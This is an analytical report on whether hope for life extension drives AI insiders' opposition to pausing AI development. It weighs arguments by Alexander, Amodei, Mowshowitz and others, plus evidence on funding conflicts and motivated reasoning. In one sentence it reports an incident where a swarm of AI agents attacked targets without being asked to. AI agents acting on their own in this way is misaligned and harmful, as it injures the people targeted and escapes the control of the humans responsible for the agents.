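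The thread ended with the question of whether long life requires AGI at all. Miller proposed that the roughly $200 billion a year he said the industry spent on AI research go instead to ageing research, which received less than $10 billion. Habryka expected the money to do far more against ageing if it were spent on AGI, because humanity "just isn't very good at turning money into medical progress on demand". He therefore believes that AGI is the best route to a much longer life, which is the main factual premise behind the hope, but he still wants AI slowed down.

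### Reasons that do not depend on the hope

Another commenter under Soares's post explained why they would not simply tell the public that AI development should stop. They put the risk nearer 25% than 90% and thought a movement to stop AI could make many possible futures much worse. They compared its supporters to the Iranian leftists who demanded an end to the Shah's regime without controlling what replaced it. Someone replied that many people in the field privately think "obviously I wish it would stop" but tell outsiders that stopping is naive. The first commenter admitted sometimes doing this and promised to express the wish more consistently. An outsider who hears only that stopping is naive could easily conclude that insiders want the race to continue.

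Grace reports similar reasoning among people she knows, who consider it sophisticated to worry about over-regulation. Some of them regard the public as a wild god that would be dangerous to wake. She disagrees because she thinks stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding excessive rules. Distrust of the public fits part of Elmore's complaint about insiders, but people can feel it without longing for the singularity.

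Elmore attributed Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic to excitement. Carlsmith may have found the job exciting, but he also considers restraint part of what safety requires. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself and not for the company, says that developing advanced AI safely depends on progress in safety techniques, the ability to judge risk, and "capability restraint", the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

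Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the fullest recent argument against one kind of pause in "Against SURA", published in autumn 2026. SURA is his name for a strategy of "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". According to Alexander, as quoted in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its supporters think a company worried about the dangers must stop even if its rivals continue. They also think that the company's employees, including those who work on safety, should quit, and that countries should restrict AI whether or not other countries do.

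Alexander wants a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but expects it to fail. The world would then have to fall back on Plan C, in which companies that take safety seriously build a lead over the others, use that lead to make their AI safe, and release it just before a more careless rival catches up. He thinks that if these companies stop alone or lose their most worried employees, Plan C becomes much less likely to succeed and a global pause becomes no more likely. Someone who would be happy never to see superintelligence could accept this argument if they believed others would build it anyway.

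Alexander can support a global halt while opposing a halt by one company because a global halt gives nobody a lead. If only the most careful company stops, the others continue, and the first superintelligence may come from somebody who cares less about safety. In a later reply, which Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He compares his position to favouring a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons without wanting any country to disarm while its enemies stay armed.

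People often confuse a joint pause with a unilateral one. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, Alexander imagines one speaker proposing that the United States and China both stop training new systems, while the other keeps objecting that China will race ahead while America pauses. The supporter admits that China might refuse or cheat and is happy to discuss that, but the opponent won't stop talking about a unilateral pause.

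Mowshowitz accepts that a global pause is the best option and that humanity may have to survive without one, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. But he expects moderate forms of unilateral stopping, on balance, to help Plan C rather than hurt it. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

Irving, who defends conditional halts, argues that Alexander has attacked a weak version of the proposal. He also disputes that companies will always agree to a conditional pause more readily than to a simple one. To honour the condition, a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about how its rivals are responding, which companies seldom do. A company that pauses alone can define the pause to suit its own teams and training runs, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with everyone else.

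Pace objects to the comparison with disarmament. He imagines drug cartels arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a militia that plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government, if it managed to stop the cartels, should reward the militia or arrest it too. Alexander compares the careful company to a country defending itself, while Pace compares it to a second attacker. Which comparison fits better depends on how much safer the careful company's superintelligence would be. If it were nearly as likely as a rival's to kill everyone, helping that company win would gain little.

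In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He says it amounts in practice to the openly nationalist plan of some technology entrepreneurs, since supporters of both plans regard themselves as the good guys and conclude that they should accelerate. He blames a change in the Bay Area's AI circles from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. Alexander once taught him to prefer methods that favour whoever is right, such as open argument, over methods that work equally well for anyone. Racing to get a lead is of the second kind. Like Elmore's complaint about a "coup", Buterin's objection is to a small group acting for everyone, and it would stand even if nobody in the group hoped to live longer.

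Other insiders object to the timing of a pause or to its effects on research. In an interview around the time of the 2023 US executive order on AI, Carl Shulman, who has long studied AI risk, said that a pause would achieve much more later, and that a voluntary pause too early could use up the chance to pause when it mattered most. He said he might think differently about a binding agreement among all the great powers.

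The essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that alignment research can make little progress while capabilities research is paused. It says that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general system to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments. This objection applies to a global pause as well as a unilateral one, but it was stronger when researchers had only weak models to work with. A pause now would leave them with systems that can prove major theorems and complete a day's work unaided. Shulman's argument for pausing later also weakens with time, because anyone who makes it should eventually be able to say when to pause.

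## Whether the hope explains the resistance: evidence and rival explanations

If hope for a transformed world makes people resist a pause, the most hopeful people should resist it most, provided their other views are similar. But some of the most hopeful people in the field support a pause.

Yudkowsky and MIRI are the clearest exceptions. Ozy Brennan, writing in Asterisk, lists beliefs that Yudkowsky shares with Andreessen, including that the future is about to become very strange and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Yet Andreessen holds that people who push for delay have the blood of the sick and starving on their hands, while Yudkowsky campaigns for a halt because he thinks nobody currently knows how to build an AGI that wouldn't wipe out humanity. In Bostrom's model, even a purely selfish person who wanted to live for centuries would do better to wait if the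 danger is that high and research can reduce it.

These cases show that the hope doesn't always produce resistance, but Elmore's more careful claim is that it tends to. Suppose 60 of every 100 hopeful insiders oppose a pause and the rest support it, while only 40 of every 100 similar insiders without the hope oppose one. Forty of every 100 hopeful insiders would then support a pause, even though the hope had turned 20 of every 100 against it.

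### Amodei and the call for a slower pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that he feels the urgency personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Yet in the same essay, published in September, he calls on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable.

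Amodei gives two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets without being asked to. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for safety researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By his own account, he entered the field in 2014 to speed up medicine. He has had the hope all along, so it can't explain why he changed his mind, though it could still have affected how much evidence of danger he needed before he did.

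However, Amodei does not support a pause. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. The second argument openly appeals to the hope that this report examines. His position counts against the idea that hopeful people oppose any slowdown, but it fits the idea that their hope weighs against a pause.

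Others also present the hope as a reason for caution. In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter stating that society may need "the option to buy time" in order "to realize AI's potential" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Critics say the companies' conduct has not matched such words. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) points out that company heads signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and then sped up, and that they released stronger models within weeks of endorsing a slower pace. The speed-up over the three years since the 2023 statement is better evidence than the recent releases, because the companies had probably trained most of those models before September.

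METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The review ended in late October, about six weeks after Amodei's first essay, so it mostly describes what Anthropic was doing before he called for restraint.

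Anthropic announced more concrete measures at the end of November. It has delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks for its next generation of models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, on top of dozens it moved earlier. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on improving later ones.

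Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, calculates that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies kept it up. Both men could be right, since Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead while doing little to reduce the danger. That would be decent evidence that its leaders are sincere but poor evidence that they are doing enough.

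Lifland and his colleagues are insiders who want AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown with China. They think making the risk very small would take many years, and they read Amodei as expecting that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. Amodei's optimism could be an honest forecast or a product of his hopes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei opens with AI's great potential and asserts, without really arguing, that things will turn out well if everyone does their job. That assertion could easily come from bias, but it could just as easily be a judgement that Amodei has good grounds for and didn't stop to defend.

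### What a survey would need to ask

No published survey of AI safety staff, EA members or LessWrong readers appears to relate support for a pause to transhumanist belief, age or the wish for a longer life. The EA Forum poll on pausing recorded what respondents wanted done but not what they hoped to gain.

Even a survey that asked about both the hope and views on a pause would be hard to interpret. Elmore argues that the hope makes people underestimate the danger, so a researcher who compared only people with the same estimate of the danger would miss the effect she describes. If the researcher compared everyone instead, a low estimate of the danger could be causing the hope, because people who already think AI is fairly safe can look forward to it more easily.

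A better test would follow the same people for several years and check whether those who hoped most at the start responded less to bad news about safety. Age and health could also help, since opinions about AI can't change how old someone is. If hope for a longer life matters, older insiders should be more impatient than younger ones, after adjusting for their typically greater wealth and seniority. LessWrong's community surveys have long asked readers their age and whether they have signed up for cryonics, the freezing of bodies or brains for later revival. Comparing those answers with views on a pause would provide a rough version of the test.

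The only evidence so far is individual testimony. Michael Dickens, who objected to the founding of Mechanize, has written that some people told him they want AI sped up for the chance to live forever. He suspects that most people who feel this way hide it. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, says he supports faster development partly because he "selfishly" wants his parents, his friends and himself to benefit in time. Elmore would predict this pattern. But Sevilla also expects full automation only around 2045 and is not very worried about a violent AI takeover. Either view could lead someone without the hope to oppose a pause.

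### Rival explanations

Dickens lists the wish for immortality among other reasons to distrust AI safety people. Most of the others are more ordinary, and each implies a different prediction about who would resist a pause and what would change their minds.

| Explanation | Who should resist a pause most | What should weaken their resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Hope for a longer life | Older or sick people who think the risk is moderate | A treatment for ageing that doesn't need AGI |
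| Shares and salaries | Staff and investors with unsold shares | Selling the shares |
| Enjoyment of machine learning | People who run experiments on new models, whoever employs them | A pause that lets their research continue |
| Access to AI companies | Evaluators and policy groups that need the companies' cooperation | Anonymity, or a law that guarantees access |
| Social ties | People with close friends at the companies | Friends who quit or speak out |
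| Strategic disagreement | People who expect rivals to carry on | A treaty that governments can verify |

Money doesn't decide everyone's position. Alexander notes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 because he thought the industry was "gambling with our lives", and probably gave up millions of dollars.

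If the most worried employees keep leaving, the remaining staff will become less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. A commenter who agreed with Dickens argued that people in the industry always resolve their safety concerns in a way that keeps the business going, and that those who won't accept this lose out. This kind of selection could produce a workforce that resists a pause without any individual reasoning badly.

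Enjoyment of the work is harder to measure. Dickens observes that many safety researchers have a background in machine learning, like doing it, and often conclude that more of it is the best way to make AI safe. A pause might take that work away. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind replied that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find plenty elsewhere. They would be "completely shocked" if half of the safety staff they had in mind were not highly motivated by reducing existential risk, though they thought it more reasonable to be sceptical of senior leaders. This is a good answer to the charge that safety researchers don't care about safety, but researchers who do care may still favour solutions they enjoy working on.

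Some insiders have given access and friendship as reasons in their own right not to try to slow AI. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes both in a summary of the case against trying. According to that case, campaigning for slower progress betrays the people who build AI, who are good friends of the safety community. Their friendship is lovely in itself and also helps ensure that the companies take safety seriously. A harsher post on the EA Forum accuses safety people of lying in public to keep their ties with the companies. Someone could want to keep these relationships without wanting to live in a transformed world.

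Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, blames the movement's closeness to the companies but also says that the movement is too open to handing the future to AI. The second charge resembles Elmore's, but a person who is content for AIs to inherit the world might oppose a pause without expecting to have a place in that world or to gain anything personally.

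Insiders most often explain their resistance to a pause as a disagreement about strategy. Gilman (2026) recounts in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that two colleagues at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon after he resigned. Neither played down the danger, though they may be wrong in other ways. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of extinction this decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who works on overseeing AI systems, said that the people closest to the technology are the most alarmed and keep building because of competitive pressure.

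If competition is the real obstacle, people who cite it should welcome a halt that also binds their rivals. Alexander does, and the signatories of the July letter partly do, since they asked for an option to buy time. But the heads of the leading American companies turned down Tegmark's 2025 statement, and Amodei's objections cite AI's benefits as well as competition.

Another strategic objection concerns what happens after a pause. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks stopping AI progress and then resuming it in a worse position would be a blunder, but is open to adjusting the speed of development as risks change. Whether the position would be worse depends on what governments and companies did during the pause, which people can debate without knowing what Leicht hopes for.

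These explanations are hard to separate because they often apply to the same people. A researcher who joins an AI company gets shares, interesting work, new friends and daily contact with colleagues who expect great things from AI. If company staff turned out to oppose a pause more than outsiders do, any of these could be the reason.

### The dispute over funding

Elmore also says that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder in AI safety, gave her unconvincing reasons for not funding work on a pause. This is only her side of the story, and a refusal would fit almost every explanation in the table, as well as ordinary doubts about a small organisation.

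The suspicion of a financial motive has a basis. Dickens looked briefly at several grantmakers and saw financial conflicts of interest at Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, but none at the Long-Term Future Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, invested in Anthropic's first funding round, announced in 2021. But Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led that round and later signed the 2023 pause letter. An investment in Anthropic therefore doesn't determine a donor's view of a pause, though it may still influence it.

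Donors who intend to give all their shares away can have a conflict of interest too, because they will have more to give if the company does well. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, predicts that Anthropic's stock market listing will bring billions of dollars to EA. Torres is a hostile critic who calls the movement a cult, and the sum rests on a guess about what shareholders will do. But if the prediction is right, many groups that own no shares will have a reason not to offend shareholders.

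Funding decisions could help separate these motives. One could compare how a funder treats pause campaigns with how it treats other political campaigns by groups of similar size and record. If it turns down both, a general distaste for advocacy, which Elmore complained of in 2023, would explain the refusals better than hope for the singularity. It would be hard to argue that a funder opposes a halt in principle if it rejected street protests but paid for research on verifying a treaty.

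### What research on motivated reasoning supports

Psychologists have good evidence that people examine unwelcome news more closely than welcome news. In an experiment Peter Ditto and David Lopez published in 1992, students tested their saliva for an invented enzyme deficiency with a paper strip that never changed colour. Students who believed that an unchanged strip meant they were ill took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test than students who believed it meant they were healthy.

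Having a side to defend also changes how people read evidence. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of volunteers the same file on a road accident and asked them to negotiate a settlement as plaintiff and defendant. When the volunteers knew their roles before reading the file, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. By analogy, someone who first studies the case for a pause after joining an AI company may read it differently from someone who studied it before applying.

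Experiments give firmer support for salaries and roles as sources of bias than for a general hope for a wonderful future. In a 2007 review of research on wishful thinking, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people often predict the outcome they want in games of chance, but found little evidence that wanting an outcome makes people think it more likely. Elmore's chain depends on something like this second effect.

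A wish to survive can also make people more careful, since they have a lot to lose by underestimating the risk. But one researcher's opinion rarely affects when a company launches its AI, so holding a comforting belief does the researcher almost no harm. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people reach the conclusions they want only when they can find reasons that seem good enough. That leaves a lot of room for bias on questions with little direct evidence, such as how hard it will be to align superintelligence or whether a treaty would hold.

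The research therefore gives us reason to expect that insiders with something at stake will lean towards convenient answers, even when they are honest. It can't establish whether any particular person has done so, or whether their answer is wrong. For instance, whether Alexander is right about unilateral pauses depends on how other companies would behave, not on whether he wants immortality.

Outsiders have more reason to ask what a company stands to gain when they can't see its evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up its competitors, which may well be true. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic is winning the AI race and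 preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, a concern that applies even if Amodei is entirely sincere.

### The same test for pause advocates

People who want to slow AI are also accused of hidden motives. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has spent decades trying to build AGI, concedes that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt but calls his resignation announcement part of a media strategy by "an organized ideological group". The friends who helped Coxon publicise his resignation may have been running a campaign, but that has no bearing on whether his warning is correct.

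O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, says that he signed the July letter because he agrees with it, and that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. He objects to critics who see only hype or an attempt to capture the regulators, but he makes the same kind of guess about motives when he suggests that these critics are partly driven by fear.

Alexander has a better reply to the claim that companies invented the danger to sell their products. Amodei was debating with Yudkowsky how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity in 2013, before he worked in technology. This is strong evidence that he didn't make up the fear for Anthropic's benefit. It doesn't show whether running Anthropic has since affected his views on what to do about the danger.

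Pause advocates have interests too. A campaigner's salary, reputation and friendships may depend on the belief that AI companies are reckless, and someone who gave up a career over that belief would find it painful to learn that the danger was small. If the saliva experiment generalizes, such a person would check good news about alignment more carefully than bad news. One could test this by showing campaigners and company researchers equally strong studies with opposite results and comparing how many flaws each group finds in each study.

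After listing his reasons for distrusting others, Dickens warned readers that they might not be able to trust him either. He said that he values future people as much as those alive now and cares a great deal about animals. He also sees a two in three chance of catastrophe if companies follow their current plans for aligning superintelligence, and admitted that this might make him too pessimistic about some strategies. Readers can take these views into account when they judge his case for slowing AI.
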